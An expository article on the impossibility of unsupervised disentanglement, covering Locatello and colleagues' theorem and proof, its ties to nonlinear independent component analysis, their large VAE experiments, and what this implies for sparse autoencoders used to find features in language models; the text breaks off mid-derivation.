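# The impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement, the disagreement among disentanglement metrics, and what both imply for sparse autoencoders

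## What would it mean to recover the true factors behind data?

In machine learning, representation learning turns raw observations, such as the pixels of an image, into lists of numbers that are easier to work with. A representation is disentangled if each number tracks one of the quantities that generated the observation. For example, one number might track an object's position and another its colour. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers built several methods for finding such representations from the observations alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this without further assumptions, and their experiments showed that scores for measuring disentanglement do not always agree. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to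 look for concepts inside language models, because they are also meant to find hidden structure without labels.

### Factors, observations and codes

Data are usually assumed to be generated in two steps. First, hidden quantities z = (z₁, z₂, …), called the factors of variation, are drawn from a distribution p(z). Then an observation x is drawn from p(x|z), the distribution of observations given z. When x is an image, there are normally far fewer factors than pixels, which is why researchers hope to find the factors.

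Take images of a coloured shape on a black background. A program picks a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour, and draws the picture. Researchers have used data sets very like this one. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) worked with 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, one for every combination of shape, 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations, and Locatello and colleagues later made a version in which each shape has a random colour. Whoever wrote the program knows the factors behind every image, and this knowledge is the ground truth. (In the coloured version Locatello and colleagues treat colour as noise and not as one of the factors to recover, so even in a data set built by hand, what counts as a factor is partly the experimenter's decision.)

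A learning method receives only x. It returns a representation, a function r that turns each image into a vector r(x), and each coordinate of that vector is a code. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) calls a representation disentangled when single codes respond to changes in single factors and stay relatively unaffected by changes in the others. In the example, one code would rise as the shape moves right and stay the same when the shape changes colour. In an entangled representation, codes mix several factors, so a code might rise both when the shape moves right and when it turns bluer. Entanglement need not destroy information, but it makes the information harder to read off and interferes with the intended uses of disentangled codes, such as changing one property of an image while leaving the rest alone.

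*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out that the field has no agreed definition beyond this intuition. Some researchers require each code to capture at most one factor (modularity). Others require each factor to be captured by a single code (compactness, or completeness). A representation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Suppose one code records horizontal position in the left half of the picture and another records it in the right half. Each code depends on only one factor, but position is split across two codes. Conversely, one code could store both position and colour by interleaving their digits. Each factor is then captured by a single code, but that code mixes two factors. Much of the disagreement among disentanglement metrics starts with choices about which properties to require.

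### Recovery up to harmless changes

Nobody can expect a method to return z exactly, because the images do not determine whether position comes before colour in the list or whether position is measured in pixels or centimetres. Theorists therefore ask whether the factors are identifiable up to an equivalence class, meaning that the data determine them except for a stated set of changes. The larger that set is, the less a method can recover about z.

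A small equivalence class allows only reordering and rescaling of the factors. If the factors are horizontal position z₁ and colour z₂, measured as a hue on a scale from red to blue, a method might return (−3z₂, 2z₁). This swaps the factors, stretches both and reverses colour, but each code still follows one factor, and a person can tell which by looking at a few images. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) similarly defines complete disentanglement as equivalence to the ground truth up to a permutation, and calls a representation partially disentangled when some but not all of the mixing has been removed. Results for nonlinear models commonly also allow a separate invertible nonlinear transformation of each factor, so z₁ might be returned as z₁³. This is also harmless, because the code still depends only on position.

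A much larger class allows any invertible linear mix. Suppose the method returns (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). An image with position 3 and hue 1 gets the codes (4, 2). Moving the shape one step to the right changes the codes from (4, 2) to (5, 3), while shifting only its hue by one step changes them from (4, 2) to (5, 1). Either change alters both codes, so the representation is entangled, although half the sum of the codes still gives the position and half their difference gives the hue. Undoing the mix is trivial for someone who knows which mix it was, but a theorem that identifies the factors only up to an invertible linear mix does not determine which one it was.

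The same freedom exists inside neural networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix M and apply the inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that read the embeddings, the network computes the same function, but the embeddings have completely different coordinates.

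Recent definitions build in the equivalence. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines disentanglement as a relation between two generative models in which varying one learned factor must change the observation exactly as varying the corresponding true factors would. Under some regularity assumptions this is an equivalence relation, and hence symmetric. A researcher can use it to establish that two models agree about the factors, but not to determine which of two disagreeing models is the true one.

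A researcher needs an inductive bias or supervision to shrink the class. An inductive bias is an assumption, built into a method or true of a data set, that favours some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Such biases can come from the design of the network or a penalty in the training objective. Locatello and colleagues stress that the method must favour a particular set of solutions, and that the data must be such that these solutions match the process that generated the data. Supervision is information about the factors beyond the observations themselves, such as position labels on a few hundred images or pairs of images known to share a colour. The 2019 theorem implies that without an inductive bias or supervision, there is no basis for choosing a disentangled solution over an entangled one.

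### The variational autoencoder

Around 2018 most unsupervised work on disentanglement started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, had introduced. An autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its own input by way of an intermediate vector. In a VAE the encoder does not output one value per code. It outputs a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve of plausible values. The training procedure draws a value from each curve, and a second network, the decoder, turns the drawn values back into an image. Training raises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data:

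log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes, and E averages over draws from it. The term E[log p(x|z)] rewards faithful reconstruction. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from a prior p(z) and penalises the encoder for the difference. The researcher fixes the prior in advance, usually as an independent standard normal distribution for each code. After training, researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation r(x).

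VAEs are attractive for disentanglement because they model data as generated in two steps, first a code and then an image, and their prior treats the code's dimensions as independent, as many people hoped the factors were. They also need no labels, unlike most of the first attempts at disentanglement. All six methods that Locatello and colleagues tested are VAEs with an altered training objective.

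The best-known alteration, the β-VAE, multiplies the divergence term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which limits how much information the codes can carry. Burgess and colleagues trained a plain VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150 on pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in two factors, its horizontal and vertical position. The plain VAE spread these factors over four codes, and the picture jumped abruptly as a code varied. The β-VAE used two codes, and small changes in either one moved the spot slightly.

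Burgess and colleagues' explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is a good example of an inductive bias. The noise on each code is independent, so the model can store one factor more precisely than another only by giving each its own code. This hypothesis relies on some factors mattering more for reconstruction than others. Horizontal and vertical position matter about equally, so the hypothesis probably explains other cases better than it explains the spot.

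### Features inside a language model

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for each word or word fragment of its input. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vectors passed from layer to layer have 512 entries. Examining these entries (the neurons, in some layers) one at a time often fails to show which concepts the vector encodes. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

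A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in Korean, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must therefore overlap. Activating one feature then looks like weakly activating others that overlap with it.

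Elhage and colleagues showed when a network makes this tradeoff. They trained a toy network to represent five unequally important features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

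Rarity helps because it keeps the overlap between features small enough to filter out. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also adds about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the other two. A unit that outputs zero below some threshold can filter out these contributions when few features are active together, but when several are active, the contributions add up and the filter fails. Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room for features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

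These ideas lead to a model of the activation x:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

The vectors g₁, …, gₙ are the true features, the directions the network uses. Each coefficient aⱼ is the strength of feature gⱼ on the current input, and nearly all the coefficients are zero. Both the directions and the coefficients are unknown.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild x from a few active units. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer. In an SAE the middle layer can be wider than the input, and the restriction falls on how many of its units are active at once, as the primer by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explains. In the design of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes activations c = (c₁, …, cₘ) and the decoder adds up directions:

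c = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W, the offsets b and e, and the directions d₁, …, dₘ are all learned. Each unit together with its direction is a latent, and the set of directions is the dictionary, which is overcomplete when m exceeds the dimension of x. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of activations, of

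‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₘ|)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes activity, and λ sets its weight. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active and gives a rougher reconstruction. The average number of latents active on an input is called L0. The directions dᵢ need a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every cᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, without making the activations any sparser. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each input.

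Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of the detailed analysis uses a dictionary of 4,096. Ordinarily, 4,096 coefficients can't be worked out from 512 numbers, because infinitely many sets of coefficients produce the same activation vector. The problem is solvable only if we assume that almost all coefficients are zero. This sparsity assumption is the inductive bias, much as the independent prior and noise are in a VAE.

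### The claim that the directions are real

This report examines the claim that the directions an SAE learns are the model's true features. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) stated the original form of this aim in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They supposed that activations are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth network features", and they wanted a dictionary in which every true feature gⱼ has an approximately equal learned counterpart dₖ.

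Bricken and colleagues are more guarded. They take no side on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they think the recurrence of similar features in different models suggests some existence beyond any one model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) present the boldest current version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a suitable kind, then under stated conditions the decomposition is unique up to reordering. They acknowledge that this does not prove that such features exist.

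The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity and does not refer to the gⱼ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), therefore treats the recovery of a specified hidden structure as something to test separately.

It is also unclear what a true feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and tentatively settled on properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Their intuition is clearer than their definition. They regard "cat" and "car" as features, and cat + car and cat − car as mixtures of features. The same sum and difference entangled position and hue in the images of coloured shapes.

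The two research programmes share a problem. In both, researchers observe x, suppose that hidden causes produced it, have no labels for those causes, and hope that training on x alone will recover them rather than a mixture that fits equally well. Disentanglement researchers look for a handful of factors behind thousands of pixels, with a nonlinear decoder in between, while SAE researchers look for thousands of features behind a few hundred dimensions and assume that the features add up. For the shape images, researchers can compare the codes with the program that drew the pictures, but nobody has the true concepts for a language model. Without those concepts, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, it is impossible to evaluate whether an SAE has recovered them.

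## Why can the data alone not reveal the factors?

Suppose one program generates each image from a randomly chosen horizontal position and hue, and a second program uses two other random quantities, each a mixture of position and hue. If the two programs are equally likely to produce any given image, no collection of images can show which program made it. Locatello and colleagues proved that such a second program always exists when the factors are independent and continuous.

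### The theorem

Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the factors, with d at least 2. Suppose their joint density is a product of separate densities, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d), which makes the factors continuous and independent. Theorem 1 states that there are infinitely many functions f such that:

- f maps the support of z (the set of values the factors can take) one-to-one onto itself;
- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u;
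- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u in the support.

The new factors are ẑ = f(z). The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ measures how much the i-th new factor changes when the j-th old factor changes slightly. If none of these derivatives is zero, every new factor responds to every old one, and Locatello and colleagues call z and f(z) completely entangled. The phrase "almost every" allows exceptions that take up no volume.

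In the condition on probabilities, z ≤ u means that every coordinate of z is at most the corresponding coordinate of u. These probabilities determine the joint distribution, so ẑ has the same distribution as z. The new factors are therefore also independent of one another, even though each depends on all the old ones.

### The proof

Rotating the factors mixes them, but usually changes their distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square evenly. Turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose corners stick out of the original square. The new coordinates are also dependent, since a point at the far left of the diamond has to be near the middle vertically.

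Normal distributions don't have this problem. Two independent standard normal variables have the joint density

(1/2π) exp(−(y₁² + y₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance and therefore leaves the distribution as it was. The proof converts the factors into normal variables, rotates those, and converts the result back:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, uᵢ = Fᵢ(zᵢ), where Fᵢ(v) = P(zᵢ ≤ v) is the factor's distribution function. A value larger than 90% of draws becomes 0.9. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all draws falls in each tenth of the range.
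2. Convert each percentile to the normal scale, yᵢ = Φ⁻¹(uᵢ), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The percentile 0.9 becomes 1.28.
3. Multiply the vector y by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entry. Orthogonal matrices (those with AᵀA = I) are the rotations and reflections, so they preserve lengths.
4. Undo the two conversions, ẑᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ((Ay)ᵢ)).

After the second step, y is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and so is Ay, by the argument about distances. The last step converts each coordinate of Ay from a normal distribution back to the original distribution for that coordinate. The new factors ẑ therefore have the same joint distribution as z.

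The conversions act on each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from A. To see that it reaches every coordinate, write sᵢ(v) = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(v)) for the two conversions together. By the chain rule,

∂ẑᵢ/∂zⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ′(zⱼ) / sᵢ′(ẑᵢ)

Both derivatives on the right are positive almost everywhere, because percentiles rise with the factor and the normal scale rises with the percentile. Aᵢⱼ is nonzero because A has no zero entries, so the product is nonzero almost everywhere.

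It remains to find such matrices. Locatello and colleagues take a number α between 0 and 0.5 and a vector v of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all equal, and set A = I − 2vvᵀ. This is a reflection. With three factors and α = 0.2, the rows of A are approximately

(0.60, −0.57, −0.57), (−0.57, 0.20, −0.80), (−0.57, −0.80, 0.20)

Each α gives a different matrix, and hence a different f, so there are infinitely many.

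"Completely entangled" requires only that the derivatives be non-zero, so they can be small. With two factors and α = 0.0001, the off-diagonal entries of A are only −0.02, and each new factor is almost a copy of an old one, up to sign. But the impossibility argument requires only one f that mixes the factors strongly, and for two factors a 45-degree rotation mixes them equally.

### A rotation worked in numbers

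Let z₁ be horizontal position and z₂ be hue, both uniform between 0 and 1, so that each value equals its own percentile. A 45-degree rotation sends a point (y₁, y₂) to ((y₁ − y₂)/√2, (y₁ + y₂)/√2).

| Position and hue | On the normal scale | After the rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
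| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.97) |

Moving the shape from 0.5 to 0.9 while holding its hue fixed raises both new factors from 0.5 to about 0.82. Changing only the hue moves them in opposite directions. Yet over many images the new factors are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, just as position and hue are.

### From the theorem to the impossibility

The second program from the start of this section draws ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ independently and uniformly, computes (z₁, z₂) = f⁻¹(ẑ₁, ẑ₂), and passes z₁ and z₂ to the first program's drawing routine as the position and hue. Since f preserves the distribution, f⁻¹ does too, and the drawing routine receives positions and hues with the same distribution as in the first program. Both programs therefore produce the same distribution of images p(x).

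The second program computes position and hue from ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Raising ẑ₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 while holding ẑ₂ at 0.5 moves the shape from position 0.5 to 0.82 and shifts its hue from 0.5 to 0.18.

Suppose an unsupervised method returns one code for position and another for hue. This representation is disentangled if the first program made the images, but entangled if the second did, because each code then responds to both of the true factors. Both programs produce the same distribution of images, so the method cannot adapt its output to the program that made them. Any representation it returns can therefore be disentangled for at most one of the two programs.

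Even infinitely many observations could not distinguish the two programs, so collecting more data won't help. Locatello makes this point in his dissertation, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), and contrasts it with supervised learning, where simple methods do become reliable as the data grow. One such method is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by looking at the most similar labelled ones.

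The theorem rules out a method that would succeed no matter which program made the images. A method may well still return position and hue on a given data set.

The ambiguity is even easier to construct for a VAE, because the usual prior is already normal and needs no conversion. One can rotate the codes and have the decoder undo the rotation before producing its output. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that the normal priors of VAEs and other deep generative models add the old rotation problem to the nonlinear one. The original and modified decoders give the same p(x), but their training scores can differ because the objective also depends on the encoder's noise. The theorem is therefore compatible with the hypothesis of Burgess and colleagues that this noise biases a β-VAE toward some codes over others. This is an inductive bias, and p(x)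 doesn't determine whether it is the right one.

### What the argument assumes

The proof requires every factor to have a density. A factor with three values, such as heart, oval and square, has none, and no one-to-one function can spread three values evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The field's own test data has such factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of the 2019 paper, lists among the limits of its experiments that all the data sets have a small number of discrete factors, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover them.

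However, discreteness alone doesn't make factors recoverable. Suppose the factors are a horizontal position a and a vertical position b, each numbered from 0 to 31, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely. Any reshuffling of the combinations leaves this distribution unchanged. One reshuffling replaces (a, b) with (a + b, a + 2b), where counting restarts at 0 after 31. A single step in either position then changes both new numbers.

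Unequal probabilities can remove this freedom. If two independent yes-or-no factors are "yes" 30% and 40% of the time, the four combinations have probabilities of 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%. No two are equal, so any reshuffling of the combinations changes the distribution.

The theorem also assumes independent factors, but dropping this assumption doesn't help the method. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that when observations are drawn independently, no fixed prior over the factors, independent or not, is enough to identify them. The construction needs only a small change. If shapes further to the right tend to be bluer, for example, we take the percentile of an image's hue among images with the same position instead of among all images. This percentile is uniformly distributed at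 every position, so it is independent of position. Converting to the normal scale, rotating and converting back then work as before.

The result depends on the method seeing only separate images, each drawn independently of the others. If the images were frames of a video, a method could have a way to detect the mixture. Suppose that, on the normal scale, position has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, hue has a correlation of 0.1, and the two never influence each other. After the 45-degree rotation, the new factors are still uncorrelated within a frame, but the first new factor in one frame has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the second new factor in the next frame. A method that looked for factors that are also unrelated to each other across frames could reject the mixture. (If position and hue had the same frame-to-frame correlation, this 0.4 would be zero and the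 test would not work.) Position labels on some of the images would also allow a method to reject the second program, since images with the same ẑ₁ can have different positions.

Finally, the generative model has to be unrestricted. The second program applies f⁻¹ before it draws, and the true process must be one that could have included this step. If a researcher knows that the images depend on the factors in some simpler way, that knowledge may rule out the second program. The best-known case is a linear map, which statisticians studied long before anyone applied VAEs to the problem.

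### The older result on independent components

In independent component analysis (ICA), a researcher observes several mixtures of independent hidden signals and tries to recover the signals. In the linear version, the observations are x = Mz, where z contains the signals and M is an unknown matrix. The signals are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, except when they are normally distributed. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that if all the signals are normal and scaled to equal variance, any rotation of them leaves the distribution of x the same, so the data can't determine which rotation is right.

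A rotation is easier to undo when the signals are not normally distributed. Two independent uniform signals fill a square, and rotating the data tilts it, so anyone who plots the data can see the tilt and reverse it. Two independent standard normal signals form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle, so the plot can't show whether the data were rotated.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* turns this picture into a short proof. Suppose the recovered signals are a rotation A of the true ones and are also independent. The logarithm of a joint density of independent variables is a sum of terms that each involve one variable, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. For any two different recovered signals k and l, this gives

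Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Aₗᵢ (log pᵢ)″ = 0

where pᵢ is the density of the i-th true signal. For standard normal signals, (log pᵢ)″ is the same constant for every i, and the equation holds for every rotation because the rows of A are perpendicular. For other densities these second derivatives vary from point to point. One can then choose a point at which they all differ, and there the equations are satisfied only if A does nothing more than reorder the signals and flip signs. The argument still works if one of the signals is normal.

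Nonlinear maps remove this advantage. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that a nonlinear function of each signal can give it any distribution, including the normal one, which restores the freedom to rotate the signals. The conversion to the normal scale in the proof of Theorem 1 does the same thing.

The impossibility result for nonlinear ICA goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952. Any two observed variables, such as people's height and weight, can be turned into independent components. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, so height and the percentile count as two independent components of the data. But we could equally start with weight and use each person's height percentile among people of the same weight, or start with height plus weight or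 almost any other function of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, because if independence is the only requirement, any observed variable could be one of the hidden components.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalised this construction. They proved that if the mixing functions are unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to build families of them. These solutions differ by more than trivial changes of order and scale. They also found that with two signals the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further assumptions hold. They conjectured that even the rotation can usually be determined, because finding it is essentially a linear ICA problem. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen adds a condition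 to the negative result, saying that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure.

### What the 2019 theorem added

Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 paper and acknowledge that readers who know this literature may not be surprised by their theorem. They say its main novelty is the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives. This adds to the earlier results, because proving that many solutions exist doesn't establish how bad they are. In Darmois's construction, one new component can be a variable that the researcher started with, and that component would be correct if the variable happened to be a true factor. Theorem 1 guarantees alternatives in which no coordinate depends on only one factor.

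In his dissertation, Locatello adds several technical differences between the two results. The older result assumes that the observations are a deterministic function of the signals and have the same dimension. The 2019 argument allows noise in p(x|z) and observations of any dimension, so it applies directly to images with thousands of pixels and a handful of factors. The older construction maps the observations x to candidate signals, while f maps one set of factors to another without changing how the image is generated.

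The 2019 theorem is still a modest mathematical advance. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* describes it as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Converting to normal variables, rotating and converting back was also already familiar in ICA. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* calls this the "rotated-Gaussian" map and treats it as a well-known obstacle, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* credits the resulting non-uniqueness to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. The theorem is important more because it stated the old obstacle in terms of disentanglement when researchers were proposing one VAE after another to achieve it without supervision.

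### Real data are not arbitrary

One objection is that the second program is contrived. Nobody would write a program that draws two mixtures and then unmixes them to get a position and a hue, and nature may not work that way either. If simple processes generate real data, it might not matter that convoluted alternatives exist.

Locatello and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the theorem doesn't necessarily rule out disentanglement in practice, because real generative processes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit. They reply that the method then needs such a bias, and that the bias has to match the data.

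Structure in the data is not enough to identify the factors if the method doesn't use it. Suppose the observations are a linear mixture of two independent uniform signals. A method restricted to linear maps can find the signals by straightening the tilted square that the data points form. But if the method accepts any pair of independent components, it cannot distinguish this solution from infinitely many nonlinear ones, even though the true process is linear.

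A strong preference in the method isn't enough either, because it may not suit the data. Time of day and cloud cover both affect the brightness and colour of an outdoor photograph, so a method that favours separate codes for brightness and colour would return two codes that each mix the two causes. The same preference would be right for images from a program that sets brightness and colour independently.

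The objection also assumes that position and hue are the natural pair of factors, which the theorem does not. If ẑ is an entangled version of z, then z is also an entangled version of ẑ, because Aᵀ, the matrix that undoes the rotation, has no zero entries either. Position and hue seem natural because people already describe pictures in those terms, or because the program that uses them is shorter. Both may be good reasons to prefer them, but a preference for familiar or simple descriptions is itself an inductive bias.

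Data can sometimes refute a bias, for example when no linear map of independent signals fits the observations. But when two biases fit equally well and favour different factors, researchers need something other than the data to choose between them. The biases of the VAEs of the late 2010s came from their priors, noise and penalties. Researchers could check whether these biases favoured the right factors only by using data sets whose factors they already knew.

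## Did methods built for disentanglement succeed in practice?

Methods built for disentanglement sometimes found the right factors, but researchers could not reliably tell the good runs from the bad ones without labels. The main evidence comes from the experiments that Locatello and colleagues published alongside their theorem in 2019. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths (the weight of each method's penalty), 50 random seeds and seven data sets. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. The 2020 version of the study added a data set of robot arm images, which brought the total to 14,400 models. The factors are known in all the data sets, so every model could be scored against them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that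 the 2019 experiments alone produced more than 150,000 scores.

### The six methods

Each method keeps the VAE's reconstruction term and changes or adds a penalty:

- β-VAE penalises the divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, with weight β.
- AnnealedVAE penalises any gap between that divergence and a target that rises during training, so the codes can carry more and more information.
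- FactorVAE penalises the total correlation of the codes, a measure of how far they are from being independent, and trains an extra network to estimate it.
- β-TCVAE penalises the same total correlation but estimates it directly from samples.
- DIP-VAE-I penalises correlations between the encoder's means, and variances of those means other than 1.
- DIP-VAE-II does the same for codes drawn from the encoder's distributions, noise included.

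To compare the penalties fairly, Locatello and colleagues gave every method the same network design, optimiser, batch size and number of codes (ten). They also fixed the six penalty strengths before seeing any results. With these shared settings, a method might have done worse than it would have under its inventors' settings. For example, the original β-TCVAE work used batches of 2,048 images, while this study used 64.

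Strengthening the penalties generally made codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, as intended. But researchers use the encoder's means as the representation, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE the means became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which acts on the means directly, kept their correlations low.

For example, suppose the means of two codes have a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 each, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each code. The drawn codes then have a correlation of only 0.09, because most of their variance is noise. The encoder can therefore satisfy a penalty on the drawn codes by adding noise, without making the means any less correlated.

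### Method, strength and luck

No method was consistently better than the others, and their ranges of scores overlapped heavily. Locatello and colleagues used least squares to predict the disentanglement scores on each data set from the method and the regularization strength. The method alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the two together explained 59%. The other 41% was variation among models that differed only in their random seed. On Cars3D, a data set of car images, a model with a good seed and a bad strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength.

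The percentages behind these averages vary widely. On Cars3D, method and strength together explain 5% of the variance in one score and 97% in another, according to the detailed results in the 2020 version. That version's text repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but its table, which includes the extra data set and an extra score, averages about 43% and 64%. The percentages also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. If they had included more extreme strengths, for example, strength might have explained more of the variance. The result is good evidence that luck matters a great deal for these six methods, but the 41% figure may not hold in other experiments.

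### Choosing a model without labels

Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to identify good runs without labels and did not find one. Such a method would make variation between seeds a minor problem, because a practitioner could train 50 models and keep the best. No rule of thumb for choosing the regularisation strength worked across methods and data sets. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior and the total correlation, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores.

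They also tested transfer, in which a practitioner finds good settings on a labelled data set and reuses them on an unlabelled one. In each trial, they drew a seed, a score and a data set at random and picked the method and strength that scored highest. They then compared a model that used those settings and a different seed with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the 2020 version's figures for the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model.

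| | Compared on the same data set | Compared on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so guessing would achieve slightly more than 50%. When both the score and the data set change, transfer is barely better than guessing (the 2019 figure was 54.9%). Good settings transferred consistently only between dSprites (images of hearts, ovals and squares) and its coloured version. Achieving the 81.9% requires labels for the data set in question, and even with them the chosen settings lose to a random model in almost one trial in five.

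Choosing the model with the best disentanglement score requires supervision, because all the scores in the study need either many labelled images or the program that generated the images. Suppose that some of 50 runs on images of coloured shapes return position and hue, while others return mixtures of the two. Picking the run whose codes best match the true positions and hues uses labels to make a choice that, by the theorem, cannot be made from the images alone. Even though each run was trained without labels, the whole procedure should therefore be compared with methods that also use labels during training, which may make better use of them.

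Locatello and colleagues also object to fixing the settings in advance, training many models, and reporting that at least one did well. Such a result shows that a good model exists but gives a practitioner no way to find it. It can also make a poor method look good, because if 2% of runs succeed by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 runs will succeed.

### Fewer labels for later tasks?

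Researchers wanted disentangled representations partly because they expected later tasks to need fewer labelled examples. The study tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from the codes. It measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with greater efficiency, although two of the scores were for one type of classifier on Shapes3D, a data set of rendered 3D scenes.

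The ratio is a crude measure, since some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios only because they were inaccurate with either number of examples. Accuracy itself rose with most disentanglement scores on dSprites and its variants, but the relationship was weak or absent on other data sets, including Cars3D. Where accuracy did rise, disentanglement may not be the reason, because some of the scores may partly reflect how much information the codes contain.

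This is only weak evidence that disentanglement is useless. The methods did not reliably produce disentangled models, and predicting the factors one by one may not depend much on how the information is arranged in the codes. Locatello and colleagues cite other work, some of it their own, that found benefits from disentanglement for fairness and abstract visual reasoning, where the arrangement matters more.

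### Why the codes sometimes line up with the factors

Given the theorem, the runs that succeeded are perhaps more surprising than those that failed. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces their success to the independent noise on each code, as Burgess and colleagues had suspected. The VAE probably uses independent noise because it makes the computation easier, but this noise also allows a rotation of the codes to change the training score.

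Let vⱼ be the variance of the noise on code j, and let cⱼ be the vector of changes in the pixels when code j increases by one unit. Ignore any codes that the model has switched off. The argument then runs as follows:

1. When the noise is small, it adds about v₁‖c₁‖² + v₂‖c₂‖² + … to the squared reconstruction error.
2. The divergence penalty charges for precision, through a term proportional to −(log v₁ + log v₂ + …). A fixed budget for this term fixes the product of the variances.
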